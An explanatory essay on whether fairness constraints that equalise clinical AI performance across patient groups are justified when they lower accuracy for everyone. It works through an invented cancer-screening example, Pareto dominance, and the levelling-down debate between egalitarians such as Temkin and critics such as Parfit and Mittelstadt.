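# When fairness constraints make everyone worse off in medical AI

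## What the dispute is about

Medical AI systems that estimate who has a disease, or who will get one, often work better for some groups of patients than for others. *Navigating fairness aspects of clinical prediction models* (Chakradeo, Huynh and colleagues, 2025) gives several examples. A risk score for type 2 diabetes, developed from data with too many white participants, overestimated the risk of white patients and underestimated that of Black patients. An American algorithm that chose people for preventive programmes used healthcare costs as a stand-in for health needs. Black patients had poorer access to care and so cost less, which made them look healthier than white patients with the same conditions. That disparity went away once the algorithm stopped using costs.

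Other gaps are harder to close. Suppose a system finds more cancers than doctors find without it, in every group, but helps one group much more than another. A hospital could use the system as it is, degrade it for the better-served group until the results match, or withhold it from everyone until somebody builds a fairer one. Researchers in machine learning have developed many fairness constraints, which are rules that force some measure of performance to be equal across groups. In practice these constraints sometimes lower accuracy for every group, including the one they were meant to help. The dispute is over whether equality between groups is ever worth that loss.

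A gap in performance between types of patients is not automatically wrong. *What makes clinical machine learning fair?*, an ethics framework for clinical models, takes fairness to mean similar performance across those types, but adds that some differences carry more ethical weight than others.

### From a risk score to a decision

A clinical prediction model uses information about a patient, such as age, blood results or a scan, to estimate the probability of a medical outcome. Doctors have to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to operate or refer, so the model flags a patient for action when the risk is above a set level, called the threshold.

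A risk threshold for treatment contains a judgement about harm. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) explain this in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* using ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Doctors often use a threshold of 10%, giving advanced surgery to women whose estimated risk is at least that high and a more conservative operation to the rest. A hospital that uses this threshold accepts up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for every malignant tumour it treats properly, so it values the benefit of the right operation on a cancer at nine times the harm of an unnecessary one. In general, a threshold t means accepting up to (1 − t)/t false alarms for each case found. Clinicians from different countries gave thresholds for ADNEX ranging from 5%, or nineteen false alarms per case, to 40%,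 or three false alarms for every two cases.

Once there is a threshold, two numbers describe how the flags turn out. Write P(a | b) for the share of people with b who also have a:

- sensitivity = P(flagged | disease)
- specificity = P(not flagged | no disease)

Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the model flags. Specificity is the share of people without the disease whom it does not flag. Lowering the threshold for flagging raises sensitivity and reduces specificity, because the model then flags more people both with and without the disease. In medicine, a missed case is usually worse than a false alarm.

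Two more measures describe the risk scores themselves:

- AUROC = P(score of a random patient with the disease > score of a random patient without it)
- calibration: P(disease | predicted risk r) = r

AUROC measures how well the model ranks patients. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The ADNEX model scored 0.91 on 894 women, 434 of whom had a malignant tumour. Calibration measures whether the predicted probabilities are right. Of patients given a 10% risk, about 10% should turn out to have the disease. A model can do well on one measure and badly on the other. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing every ADNEX estimate by 100 would leave the AUROC unchanged, but even a woman at extremely high risk would then fall below the threshold for advanced surgery. Similarly, if a model ranks patients equally well in two groups but underestimates risk in one of them,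 a single threshold will miss more cases in that group even though the AUROCs are equal.

### What it means to demand parity

A parity constraint takes one of these measures, or something like it, and requires that it be equal across groups. Three constraints come up again and again:

- demographic parity: P(flagged | group 1) = P(flagged | group 2)
- equal opportunity: P(flagged | disease, group 1) = P(flagged | disease, group 2)
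- equalized odds: equal opportunity, and also P(flagged | no disease, group 1) = P(flagged | no disease, group 2)

Demographic parity requires a model to flag the same share of each group. Equal opportunity requires equal sensitivity across groups, and equalized odds requires equal specificity as well.

Demographic parity fits medicine badly whenever a disease is more common in one group. If 2% of one group and 1% of another have a cancer, a perfect test flags 2% and 1%, which breaks the rule that both groups be flagged at the same rate. To comply, the test would have to miss half the cancers in the first group, or flag as many healthy people as sick ones in the second, or do some of each. Partly to avoid this problem, Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed equalized odds and equal opportunity, both of which a perfect test satisfies.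 They were thinking of decisions like lending, where people who would repay a loan should have the same chance of getting one. In medicine the equivalent is that people with the disease should have the same chance of being flagged in every group.

A useless test can satisfy these measures too. Hardt and colleagues note that a predictor that flags everyone, or no one, trivially meets equalized odds. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, call such measures underspecified because they require two numbers to match without specifying what the numbers should be. Accuracy, the share of predictions that are correct, is a poor safeguard here. When fewer than 1% of people have a cancer, a model that never flags anyone is more than 99% accurate, and its sensitivity is zero in every group. *OxEnsemble* (2025), a paper on classification with little data,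 gives the same warning about equal opportunity in unbalanced datasets.

A hospital also cannot generally have every kind of parity at once. Hardt and colleagues cite a result by Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan that a score calibrated within each group will not, in general, satisfy equalized odds, so someone has to choose which kind of parity to prioritize.

Two other rules do not require equality between groups. Minimax fairness means choosing the model whose worst-served group has the lowest possible error, however large the gap between groups. A minimum rate constraint requires every group to reach a set level, such as 80% sensitivity, and lets groups exceed it by any amount.

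### A screening programme

In an invented example, a health service screens two groups of people for a cancer, and 1,000 people in each group have it. Doctors working alone find 70% of the cancers in group 1 and 65% in group 2. A developer offers an AI system to help them. Specificity is 90% for both groups whatever the service does, so false alarms stay the same and the options differ only in how many cancers are missed. In this example, doctors also act on every flag, and every cancer found is worth finding.

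The service could withhold the system and carry on as before. It could deploy the system as trained, which raises sensitivity to 90% in group 1 and 75% in group 2. It could deploy the system but cap its sensitivity for group 1 at 75%. It could ask the developer to retrain the system with a penalty for any gap between the groups, which gives 72% for both. Or it could have the developer shift part of a fixed budget for data and development from group 1 to group 2, which gives 84% for group 1 and 80% for group 2. No version within the budget that reaches 80% for group 2 exceeds 84% for group 1.

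| Option | Sensitivity, group 1 / group 2 | Missed cancers, group 1 / group 2 | Missed cancers, total | Gap (percentage points) | Pareto-dominated by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold | 70% / 65% | 300 / 350 | 650 | 5 | all four others |
| Deploy as trained | 90% / 75% | 100 / 250 | 350 | 15 | none |
| Cap group 1 | 75% / 75% | 250 / 250 | 500 | 0 | deploy, shift |
| Penalised training | 72% / 72% | 280 / 280 | 560 | 0 | deploy, cap, shift |
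| Shift effort to group 2 | 84% / 80% | 160 / 200 | 360 | 4 | none |

Deploying the system as trained saves 200 people in group 1 and 100 people in group 2 from a missed cancer. Both groups are better off than they were with doctors alone, but the gap in missed cancers between them has tripled, and group 2's share of missed cancers has risen from 54% to 71%. Judged only by the gap, the system makes inequality worse, but it also prevents 300 missed cancers in total.

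To apply the cap, the service would have to make some decisions at random, as the method of Hardt and colleagues does. Raising the threshold for group 1 would lower sensitivity, but it would also reduce that group's false alarms, so specificity would no longer match, and equalized odds requires both to match. With specificity at 90%, the service could instead ignore the scores of about 19 in every 100 people in group 1 and flag a tenth of those people at random. Sensitivity in group 1 would then fall to 75%, specificity would stay at 90%, and 150 more people in that group would have an undetected cancer.

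Some clinical researchers already plan to act on gaps between groups. The protocol for *An AI-Assisted Tool to Predict Continuous Glucose Monitor Adherence in Children*, a study of children with type 1 diabetes in Oman, sets a limit on differences in the share of cases the model misses. If that share differs between groups of children by more than 10 percentage points, the researchers will adjust the threshold for each group and evaluate the model again before deployment. In the screening example, the system as trained would fail this check because its gap is 15 points. The other four options would pass, including the one that misses 650 cancers. The check is a sensible warning, but the result depends on which threshold the researchers move and in which direction.

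### Three kinds of loss

The dispute is about who is worse off, compared with the system as trained, when the service picks a fairer alternative. People often confuse the different answers.

Penalised training makes every group worse off. Group 1 has 180 more missed cancers, and group 2, which the penalty was supposed to help, has 30 more. Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022) found the same pattern when they tested fairness methods on image classifiers in *Leveling Down in Computer Vision*. On a dataset of face photographs, a stronger constraint shrank the gap in sensitivity but also lowered accuracy for the worst-served group. Researchers who trained clinical models for parity in the same period reported similar losses. The problem persists, and *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) reviews methods designed to keep any group's performance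 from deteriorating.

Under the cap, only the better-served group loses and nobody gains, since Group 2 still has 250 missed cancers. This is levelling down in its traditional sense, and it also happens outside medicine. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) reports simulations of an advertising platform that had to satisfy a fairness constraint while advertisers competed for the attention of men and women. When the effects of competition were large, the platform did best by showing men fewer high-stakes advertisements and women no more than before. Requiring the platform to keep the total number of these advertisements constant fixed this, because at least one group then had to benefit.

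When the service shifts effort to group 2, group 1 has 60 more missed cancers and group 2 has 50 fewer. Chakradeo and colleagues have this kind of trade in mind when they ask whether it is justifiable to reduce performance for previously advantaged groups in order to improve outcomes for disadvantaged ones. That question is hard, and an objection to levelling down does not answer it, because the objection applies only to the penalised system and the cap.

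A trade between groups can be hard to tell from a needless loss. Mittelstadt and colleagues call a loss to the better-served group levelling down when it does nothing to bring about a gain for the worse-served group. They imagine a lung cancer risk model that misses more cases among Black patients than among white patients. Its developers first relabel some Black patients from low to high risk, choosing those about whom the model was least sure. This finds more cancers but causes more false alarms, and the developers stop when further changes would reduce accuracy too much. They then close the remaining gap by relabelling some white patients from high to low risk. Someone who sees only the result may well call it a trade, because one group gained and the other lost. But the white patients' loss did not help the Black patients, whose gain was complete before the second step began.

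Mittelstadt and colleagues complain that such cases are impossible to spot because researchers tend to publish the difference between two groups and leave out the two figures behind it. In the screening example, the cap and the penalised system would look the same in a report that gives only the gap, because both have a gap of zero, but the penalised system misses 60 more cancers, 30 in each group.

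Whether the penalised system makes patients worse off also depends on what it is compared with. It misses 20 fewer cancers in group 1 and 70 fewer in group 2 than doctors working alone, so a hospital that adopted it could truthfully say that no group was worse off than before. The groups are worse off only in comparison with the better system that the hospital could have had. By the same comparison, withholding that better system to keep the gap smaller is also a form of levelling down, because it leads to 200 more missed cancers in group 1 and 100 more in group 2 than deploying it would.

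### Pareto dominance and the three positions

An option is Pareto-dominated when another option is at least as good for every group and better for at least one. The term comes from welfare economics. In the example, deploying the system as trained dominates the cap, because group 1 does better without the cap and group 2 does equally well either way. It also dominates penalised training and withholding the system. This leaves two undominated options, deploying the system as trained and shifting effort to group 2. Neither dominates the other, because group 1 does better under the first and group 2 does better under the second.

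Zietlow and colleagues plot this on a graph, with accuracy for the best-served group on one axis and accuracy for the worst-served group on the other. The best models available form a curve. Moving along the curve trades one group's accuracy for the other's. If a developer's model falls inside the curve, another available model would be more accurate for at least one group and no less accurate for the other.

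Dominance here concerns groups, and a group can gain while some of its members lose. In group 2, the deployed system finds 750 cancers and the doctors alone find 650, a net gain of 100. But the system misses cancers in 250 people, and the doctors might have caught some of those, say 20. In that case, the system finds 120 cancers that the doctors would have missed, and those 20 people are worse off.

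The term "Pareto efficient" can also cause confusion. Zietlow and colleagues point out that some researchers use it for a model that offers the best available balance between overall accuracy and a fairness measure. That definition counts equality as a benefit, so the cap is efficient because no other option in the table has both as small a gap and fewer missed cancers. This report's definition counts only the results for each group, which makes the cap inefficient. Two people can therefore look at the same table and disagree about whether the cap is wasteful because they disagree about whether equality has value of its own.

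Egalitarians, defenders of the Pareto principle, and prioritarians give different answers. Egalitarians hold that it is bad in itself if some people are worse off than others. Parfit calls this the Principle of Equality in *Equality or Priority?* (1995). Strict egalitarians care about nothing else in a distribution, while pluralist egalitarians also care about people's welfare. Defenders of the Pareto principle hold that a dominated option is always worse than the option that dominates it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* (2025) states this claim for individual people and calls it Strong Pareto. Prioritarians hold that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is, regardless of how anyone else is doing.

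## The case for equality between groups, even at a cost

The patients in group 2 of the screening example did nothing to cause the test's lower accuracy for their group. The developer may have had fewer scans from people like them, or the cancer may be harder to see in their tissue. Either way, they are more likely than patients in group 1 to have a cancer that goes undetected. In *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection*, the philosopher Larry Temkin holds that it is unfair, and therefore bad, for some people to be worse off than others through no fault or choice of their own. On this view, equality has value in itself, apart from any good it does.

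Valuing equality is different from wanting to help people who are badly off. Temkin compares a population where some people are at level 20 and others at level 10 with one where some are at 2,000 and others at 1,000. Many people would call the second population better overall, but the gap has grown from 10 to 1,000, and Temkin finds it hard to deny that the inequality is worse. On a smaller scale, the screening system also raises sensitivity in both groups while widening the gap between them. An egalitarian can welcome the improvement and still regret the wider gap.

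### How much equality is worth

Parfit uses three imaginary outcomes to separate strict egalitarians from pluralists. In the first, everyone is at 150. In the second, half the people are at 199 and half at 200. In the third, half are at 101 and half at 200. A strict egalitarian thinks the first outcome is best because it is the only one without inequality. Most pluralists would prefer 199 and 200 to 150 for everyone, since everyone gains a great deal and the inequality is tiny. But they would prefer 150 for everyone to 101 and 200, because one half's gains would barely exceed the other half's losses.

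In the screening example, a strict egalitarian who looked only at the gap in sensitivity would rank the cap and the penalised system joint first, even though the penalised system misses more cancers in both groups. Mittelstadt and colleagues argue that research on fair machine learning has become strictly egalitarian by default. Most researchers in the field define fairness as shrinking gaps while keeping as much of the original accuracy as possible. The accuracy requirement would break the tie in favour of the cap. But a developer who closes the gap first and considers accuracy only afterwards will still choose the cap over the version that reaches 84% and 80%, even though both groups do better under that version.

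Pluralists have to decide how much a smaller gap is worth, and Parfit says they have no principled way of doing so. They can only claim that a particular balance seems right. For two groups of equal size, one simple rule is:

value = average sensitivity − c × gap

Here c is the number of points of average sensitivity that someone would give up to close the gap by one point. It is zero for someone who places no value on equality and infinitely large for a strict egalitarian.

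| Option | Sensitivity, group 1 / group 2 | c = 0 | c = 0.2 | c = 0.6 | c = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold | 70% / 65% | 67.5 | 66.5 | 64.5 | 57.5 |
| Deploy as trained | 90% / 75% | 82.5 | 79.5 | 73.5 | 52.5 |
| Cap group 1 | 75% / 75% | 75 | 75 | 75 | 75 |
| Penalised training | 72% / 72% | 72 | 72 | 72 | 72 |
| Shift effort to group 2 | 84% / 80% | 82 | 81.2 | 79.6 | 74 |

Someone who gives equality even a little weight (c above about 0.05) will prefer shifting effort to group 2 over deploying the system as trained. The cap beats deployment once c passes 0.5, but it becomes the best option only once c passes 1.75. The penalised system is never the best option, because the cap has the same gap and finds more cancers. The egalitarian case is therefore strongest as a reason to put more effort into group 2. It supports the cap only if nobody can improve the results for group 2, or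 if equality matters much more than finding cancers.

### The levelling down objection

Even a pluralist who would never choose the cap must accept that it is in one way good. If inequality is bad in itself, its disappearance must be in one way a change for the better, however it happens. Anyone who holds this view must say that a natural disaster is in one way welcome if it strips better-off people of everything extra they had and helps nobody else. If they also object to natural inequalities, they must say it would be in one way better to blind everyone who can see, even though this would not help people who are already blind. Parfit named this problem the levelling down objection, though Temkin notes in *Egalitarianism Defended* that opponents of equality had long relied on the idea.

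Parfit notes that pluralists can agree it would be wrong to blind sighted people, because they also care about welfare. Their critics must therefore make the stronger claim that nothing about levelling down is good. In the screening example, they must claim that nothing counts in favour of the cap compared with deploying the system as trained.

Temkin thinks the objection gets its force from a hidden premise, which he calls the Slogan: one situation cannot be better or worse than another in any respect unless it is better or worse for someone in some respect. On this premise, because the cap is better for no one, it is better in no respect, and the smaller gap is not an improvement even in itself. Parfit discusses the same premise as the Person-affecting Claim, but does not think it can strengthen the objection. He finds it more plausible that levelling down is in no way good than that nothing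 can be good unless it is good for someone. He also does not call the objection decisive.

Temkin attacks the premise with a story about two afterlives. In the first, saints live better than sinners, in proportion to how well they behaved on earth. In the second, everyone is at least as well off as in the first, but the sinners are better off than the saints. The second afterlife is worse for nobody, so according to the Slogan it cannot be worse in any respect. Yet most people would think something is wrong with a world in which mass murderers do better than saints. If so, an outcome can be worse in some way without being worse for anyone, and inequality might be bad in the same way.

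The economist and philosopher John Broome replied that the second afterlife is worse for the saints, because they suffer an injustice and suffering an injustice is bad for a person. Temkin answers that the saints might live in a separate heaven and never learn that the sinners exist, and it is hard to see how their lives would then be any worse. He also imagines a world with no saints, where sinners live as well as saints deserve to. He thinks this world is still unjust, but it would be odd to say that the injustice is bad for the sinners.

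This last case may support equality less than Temkin needs. It shows that what a person deserves can matter even if nobody is worse off, but desert here depends only on the person's own conduct, whereas equality always depends on a comparison with someone else. Doran (2001), in *Reconsidering the Levelling-down Objection against Egalitarianism*, argues that the objection rests on a different claim from the one Temkin rejects. Doran distinguishes ideals that tie value to individuals in a particular way from those that do not, and holds that someone can consistently reject egalitarianism while accepting many other ideals that go beyond what is good or bad for people. If so, Temkin could be right about the Slogan and the levelling down objection could still succeed.

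Temkin accepts the conclusion that his critics find absurd, that a world in which only some people are blind is unfair and so in one respect worse than a world in which everyone is blind. He would still not blind anyone, because equality is not all that matters. Parfit (2012) argues that this does not avoid the objection, because a moral theory can give the right verdict overall and still be mistaken about which facts count in favour of an outcome, and such mistakes are reasons to reject it. The two sides seem to reach a standoff. Someone who sees no unfairness in the 90% and 75% results will not see any in the blindness case, and Temkin gives no argument that would compel them to.

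### What "better in one respect" means

The reply that levelling down is better in one respect but worse overall depends on being able to separate the respects. Brown (2003), in *Giving Up Levelling Down*, sets out the usual picture. Egalitarians can deny that levelling down ever makes things better overall, but cannot deny that it may make them better in at least one respect. Prioritarians do deny this. The difficulty is to say what "better in a respect" means, and the simple rule for pluralists shows why. Where group 1 is at least as well served as group 2, two formulas always give the same value:

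average − c × gap = (½ − c) × group 1 + (½ + c) × group 2

With c at 0.2, the right-hand side gives 0.3 of group 1's sensitivity plus 0.7 of group 2's. Deploying the system as trained scores 79.5 and the cap scores 75, as before. The cap is better in one respect under the left-hand formula, because the gap is smaller, but in no respect under the right-hand one, because it lowers group 1's result and leaves group 2's unchanged. Two people could therefore agree about every choice a hospital faces and still disagree about whether the cap is better in any respect. An egalitarian might answer that the right-hand formula still compares the groups, since it always gives the larger weight to whichever group is behind. *What Is the Difference Between (Moderate) Egalitarianism and Prioritarianism?* (2003) questions the standard picture in a similar way. It argues that the usual definition of egalitarianism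 assumes a particular context, and that once this is clear egalitarians can define their view differently.

If c is above one half in the formula, the weight on group 1 becomes negative, and making group 1 worse off counts as an improvement overall. Parfit calls people who accept this Strong Egalitarians and those who do not Moderates. Anyone who thinks that levelling down is never an improvement overall has to keep c at or below one half, so the levelling-down objection restricts pluralists even if it does not refute them. Gustafsson (2020) argues in *The Levelling-Down Objection and the Additive Measure of the Badness of Inequality* that, on one way of measuring how bad inequality is, the objection minimizes the weight that this badness could have.

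Other egalitarians deny that their principle favours levelling down. Christiano and Braynen (2008), in *Inequality, injustice and levelling down*, define an ideal distribution, in which average welfare is as high as possible and everyone has an equal share. The further the world is from that ideal, the more unjust it is. Making everyone worse off moves the world away from the ideal, so equality and welfare no longer conflict.

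In the screening example, the highest average sensitivity is 82.5%, so the ideal is 82.5% for both groups. The penalised system falls 10.5 points short of this in each group, and the cap falls 7.5 points short. Deploying the system as trained puts group 1 at 7.5 points above the ideal and group 2 at 7.5 points below it. By ordinary distance, the deployed system is no closer to the ideal than the cap. Christiano and Braynen adopt a rule under which an option is always less unjust than any option it Pareto-dominates, which requires a shortfall to count for more than an equal excess. This gives the verdict that most people want, but the verdict depends largely on the added rule. The ideal also fits money better than medicine, because people can share out a sum of money equally, but nobody can transfer 7.5 points of sensitivity from group 1 to group 2.

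### Groups and individuals

Temkin objects to unfairness between people, while a parity constraint compares group averages, and equalising those averages can make individuals less equal. One way to measure inequality among the 2,000 people with cancer in the example is to count the pairs in which one person's cancer was found and the other's was missed. If the service deploys the system as trained, it finds 1,650 cancers and misses 350, which makes 577,500 such pairs. The cap raises the number to 750,000, and penalised training raises it to 806,400. By this count, both ways of closing the gap between the groups leave patients less equal, because more cancers are missed.

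In *The Fair Chances in Algorithmic Fairness*, Castro and Loi argue that parity constraints do not give individuals equal chances of getting a good, such as an accurate prediction. A model can have 75% sensitivity in both groups even if one patient with the disease is almost certain to be diagnosed and another in the same group has almost no chance. The philosopher Sune Holm had argued that parity constraints apply a principle of fairness proposed by Broome, and they reply that in this setting Broome's principle requires equal chances for individuals.

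An egalitarian could still care about groups for their own sake. If group 2 also has lower incomes and worse access to doctors, a gap in screening adds to a pattern of disadvantage that its members share, which a count of individual pairs does not measure. But this reason supports parity only for groups with such a history, not between any two groups that a developer happens to compare.

### Equality as a duty

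Everything so far concerns which outcomes are better. Parfit calls egalitarians telic if they think inequality makes an outcome worse. Deontic egalitarians think people should sometimes aim for equality for another moral reason, usually justice. Because they don't think inequality makes an outcome worse, they can agree that a disaster that levels everyone down is in no way good.

Defenders of parity constraints can make the same kind of argument. A hospital that uses a system with 90% sensitivity in one group and 75% in the other treats the two groups differently, and on this view it owes them equal treatment. This claim is about how the hospital should act and does not imply that 75% for both groups would be a better outcome, so Parfit's objection does not apply.

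Whether the defence succeeds depends on what the duty is. Parfit suggests that a deontic egalitarian may have reason to remove an inequality only when, and only because, doing so benefits the people who are worse off. This duty never leads to levelling down, but it cannot justify a parity constraint, which requires equal sensitivity whether or not group 2 gains. A stricter duty to treat groups equally whatever the result does justify the constraint, but it also obliges the hospital to leave 150 more cancers undetected in group 1 without helping anyone in group 2. The only reason the hospital could give those 150 patients is that another group's test was no better. The levelling down objection then applies to the duty itself. The philosopher Frej Klem Thomsen examined three prominent accounts of fairness that might explain why indirect discrimination by algorithms is bad, and found all three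 vulnerable to objections of this kind. Thomsen argues instead that such discrimination is bad because it causes harm.

The deontic view is more helpful for judging how a gap came about. Parfit imagines people who want equal shares only to avoid favouritism. If they clearly tried to share something out equally and the procedure innocently failed, they have no reason to correct the result. In the screening example, suppose the developer had collected plenty of scans from both groups and the system still did worse for group 2 because the cancer is harder to see in that group. Deontic egalitarians of this kind would not object. But if the developer used mostly scans from group 1 because they were cheaper to get, that is unequal treatment, and the people in group 2 have a grievance even if the system helps them. Collecting more scans from group 2 would address the grievance, but the cap does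 not add any.

In *What Should Egalitarians Believe?*, O'Neill argues that the most plausible forms of egalitarianism do not fit neatly on either side of Parfit's distinction. He argues that people need an account of the different ways inequality can be bad, many of which involve its effects, before they can know where equality matters.

### Equality for the sake of its effects

Relational egalitarians care about whether people live together as equals, without stigma, servility or domination, so they object to unequal shares mainly because of their effects on relations between people. Parfit mentions such effects, including conflict, loss of self-respect, and some people coming under the power of others. He thinks that anyone who values equality for these reasons values it as a means. The argument therefore doesn't show that equality matters in itself, but this also makes it much harder to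 attack. If levelling down spares people from stigma, it is good for someone, and the levelling-down objection no longer applies.

A health service that knowingly uses a better test for one group than for another might seem to care less about the second group. But the cap would not obviously make a better impression. Mittelstadt and colleagues include stigma, loss of solidarity and unequal concern among the harms that levelling down itself can cause. Under the cap, the service throws away working results from group 1 and does nothing more for group 2, so the statistic looks better but patients in group 2 do not get the greater concern they hoped for.

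Trust is a more promising argument, because it can change how many people are treated. A group that doctors have mistreated in the past may hear that a new system works worse for its members and stay away from screening. Suppose that, for this reason, only 800 of the 1,000 people with cancer in group 2 attend in the example, and the deployed system finds 600 of their cancers. If the cap restored enough trust to raise attendance to 900, the system would find 675. Group 2 would gain 75 diagnoses and group 1 would still lose 150, so the cap would be a trade between groups rather than a case of levelling down. Attendance in group 2 would have to reach 1,000 to keep the total number of missed cancers the same. That is a lot to expect from an adjustment that doesn't make any patient's test more accurate, and the service could also try to earn trust by improving the test.

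Philosophers call a good positional if it is worth less to a person when other people have more of it. A qualification, for example, helps a job applicant less if every rival has a better one. *Priority and Position* discusses an argument that even people who don't value equality for its own sake should sometimes level down such goods, because taking from the better off improves the position of the worse off. The argument extends to health, which may also have positional aspects. Attempts to remove an entrenched advantage rest on a similar idea. If a family's connections secure a place at a good school, ending that advantage frees the place for another child.

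When the system finds a cancer in group 1, it takes nothing from patients in group 2, and missing that cancer frees no resources for finding one in group 2. Mittelstadt and colleagues consider whether removing entrenched advantage could justify levelling down, and find this justification a poor fit for cancer screening.

The exception is when treatment is scarce. Suppose the health service can operate on only 1,500 patients and treats them in random order. The deployed system finds 900 cancers in group 1 and 750 in group 2, so about 818 patients in group 1 and 682 in group 2 have operations. Under the cap, the service finds 750 in each group and treats them all. Group 2 gets about 68 more operations because the two groups compete for the same surgeons. But the service could get the same result by using the system as trained and reserving half the operations for each group. The other 150 patients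 in group 1 would at least know they had cancer, and could have an operation as soon as more surgeons were available. It therefore makes more sense to change how scarce treatment is allocated than to make diagnosis worse.

### Degrading a system to force a repair

There is also a case for levelling down as a temporary measure. Mittelstadt and colleagues consider the possibility that degrading a system could pressure its developers to fix it. If the system works well for most patients, the developer has a product it can sell and little reason to collect expensive data on the rest. Patients in group 1, who may have more political influence, have no reason to complain. Once the service caps the system, group 1 shares the consequences of its failings and has an interest in getting them fixed. Defenders can also say that the measure levels nobody down in the long run, because group 2 eventually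 gets a better test.

The argument is coherent, but it depends on the pressure working quickly. Suppose a repaired system would reach 90% sensitivity in both groups. In each round of screening, the cap adds 150 missed cancers in group 1, and the lack of a repair adds 150 in group 2. If the cap lasts for two rounds, it must bring the repair forward by at least two rounds to avoid increasing the total number of missed cancers. So it makes sense only if the developer would otherwise have taken at least four rounds. Somebody who gives extra weight to group 2 because its members are worse off could accept a smaller speed-up, but would still need some. If the gap exists because the cancer is hard to see in group 2, pressure won't close it until someone invents a better scan.

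Degrading the system also harms patients more than the developer, which may lose a little reputation while 150 patients per round go home with an undetected cancer. A health service could instead withhold part of the developer's payment until sensitivity in group 2 reaches 80%, or set a date after which it will look for another product. These measures give the developer a more direct incentive without causing missed diagnoses. Degradation looks reasonable only when the service has no such leverage, or when the system does so little good that making it worse hardly harms patients. Mittelstadt and colleagues think that the argument from pressure, like the one from entrenched advantage, fits cancer screening badly. Refusing to deploy a system until it is fairer is a similar tactic, with its own drawbacks.

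### Equal health as a goal

Health researchers have worked with egalitarian definitions for decades, and have mostly built in protection against levelling down. *The ideal of equal health revisited* (Norheim and Asada, 2009) quotes the health economists Culyer and Wagstaff, who define an equitable distribution of health care as one that leads to an equal distribution of health. They add that this definition will almost certainly need a side condition that policymakers should not deliberately reduce some people's health to achieve greater equality. The philosopher Norman Daniels builds the protection into the goal itself by defining the pursuit of equality as "levelling up", or bringing everyone in less than full health to the status of the healthy.

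Under Norheim and Asada's weak principle of health equality, every person or group should have equal health, except where equality is possible only by making someone less healthy or where technology does not allow further improvement. They illustrate the second exception with deaths from AIDS, which were not unfair in the early 1980s, when nobody knew how to prevent or treat the disease, but would be unfair now. By this standard, a gap in screening is a misfortune if it exists because no scanner can detect certain tumours, but it is unfair from the start if a developer could have prevented it by collecting more scans.

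They add a principle of fair trade-offs, which limits the pursuit of equality when it requires unacceptable sacrifices of overall health or of other goods such as education. The screening system involves a trade-off of this kind. Shifting effort to group 2, rather than deploying the system as trained, cuts the gap by 11 points but results in 10 more missed cancers in total. People who care at all about equal health would probably accept that trade-off.

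The side condition is weaker than it looks, though, because it depends on what counts as reducing a person's health. Suppose it only bans taking away health that people already have. The cap and the penalised system both find more cancers than doctors working alone, so a hospital that had never used the system as trained could adopt either one and satisfy Culyer and Wagstaff's condition. It would break the condition only if it had deployed the system as trained and then degraded it, even though patients in group 1 would have just as many undetected cancers in both cases. To rule out the cap in every case, the condition has to compare it with the best results the hospital could have offered.

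## The case against losses that help no one

Defenders of the Pareto principle hold that a hospital should never choose a system if another one it could use would be better for some group and worse for none. In the screening example, the only options left are deploying the system as trained and shifting effort to group 2. The principle still allows gaps of any size between groups, and it allows group 1 to lose something as long as group 2 gains.

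### Duties to patients

Ustun, Liu and Parkes (2019), in *Fairness without Harm*, base a similar rule on two principles of medical ethics, beneficence (doing the best one can for a patient) and non-maleficence (doing no harm). They infer that developers should make a medical model as accurate as possible for each group without harming any group. They accept parity as a standard for hiring or sentencing, where a system that treats groups differently may perpetuate wrongful discrimination.

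Beneficence and non-maleficence both concern what a doctor does for a particular patient, and neither depends on how other patients fare. Suppose the uncapped screening system would have found a cancer that the capped one missed. The doctor who used the capped system failed that patient, and no one else benefited. Non-maleficence alone has the same weakness as Culyer and Wagstaff's side condition, because it doesn't rule out the cap at a hospital that has never used the uncapped system. Beneficence does rule it out, because the hospital could have done better for group 1 without making group 2 worse off.

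An egalitarian can object that the derivation leaves out justice, which concerns how benefits and burdens are shared. Justice is also among the principles in the textbook by Beauchamp and Childress that Ustun and colleagues cite. It often limits what a doctor can do for one patient, for example when another patient needs the same bed. But group 2 gains nothing from what the cap takes away from group 1, so anyone who defends the cap by appeal to justice must hold that equal results matter even when nobody receives more, which is the view that the levelling down objection challenges.

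### The argument of Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell

Mittelstadt and colleagues reach the same verdict without relying on medical codes. Their argument has roughly five steps:

1. Developers can satisfy a parity constraint by improving results for the worse-served group, by worsening them for the better-served group, or by doing both.
2. In medicine, an accurate result is valuable to a patient whatever anyone else gets, so making results worse is a harm.
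3. A gain for another group can justify the harm, but only if the gain depends on it.
4. Without such a gain, the harm is justified only if equality matters above all else, or if the harm has good indirect effects.
5. Few people accept the first of these, and researchers who enforce parity rarely try to show the second.

They conclude that levelling down can rarely be justified in machine learning. The third step is why they judge the two changes in the lung cancer example differently. The false alarms among Black patients are a side effect of finding more of their cancers, whereas the extra missed cancers among white patients help no one.

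The fourth step is incomplete because strict egalitarianism and indirect effects are not the only grounds for choosing the cap over deployment. A person can care about welfare and still choose the cap, as Parfit's Strong Egalitarians would. This makes little difference in practice, because such a person would usually prefer to shift effort to group 2 when possible.

Mittelstadt and colleagues call the field's strict egalitarianism a default because they think most researchers have not considered any of this. The field's tools measure little besides the gap, so developers can correct only the gap. Mittelstadt and colleagues accept measuring gaps, which can warn that a system is failing some patients, but they object to using the gap to decide which model to deploy. A few researchers do defend strict equality openly. The paper cites Kuppler and colleagues, who saw no obvious reason why some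 people should deserve or need a higher chance of a prediction error than others. Mittelstadt and colleagues reply that this overlooks the harm done by raising the error rate of the group that had the lower one.

Evidence from outside medicine suggests that the worry about measuring only gaps is justified. Under a legal settlement over discrimination, Meta changed how it delivers some ads, and the settlement measured compliance by how closely an ad's audience matched its intended audience. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) points out that Meta could comply even if the total number of people reached fell. Its experiments with real ads found that the new system reduced the measured differences but also raised costs for advertisers, so fewer people saw ads for opportunities.

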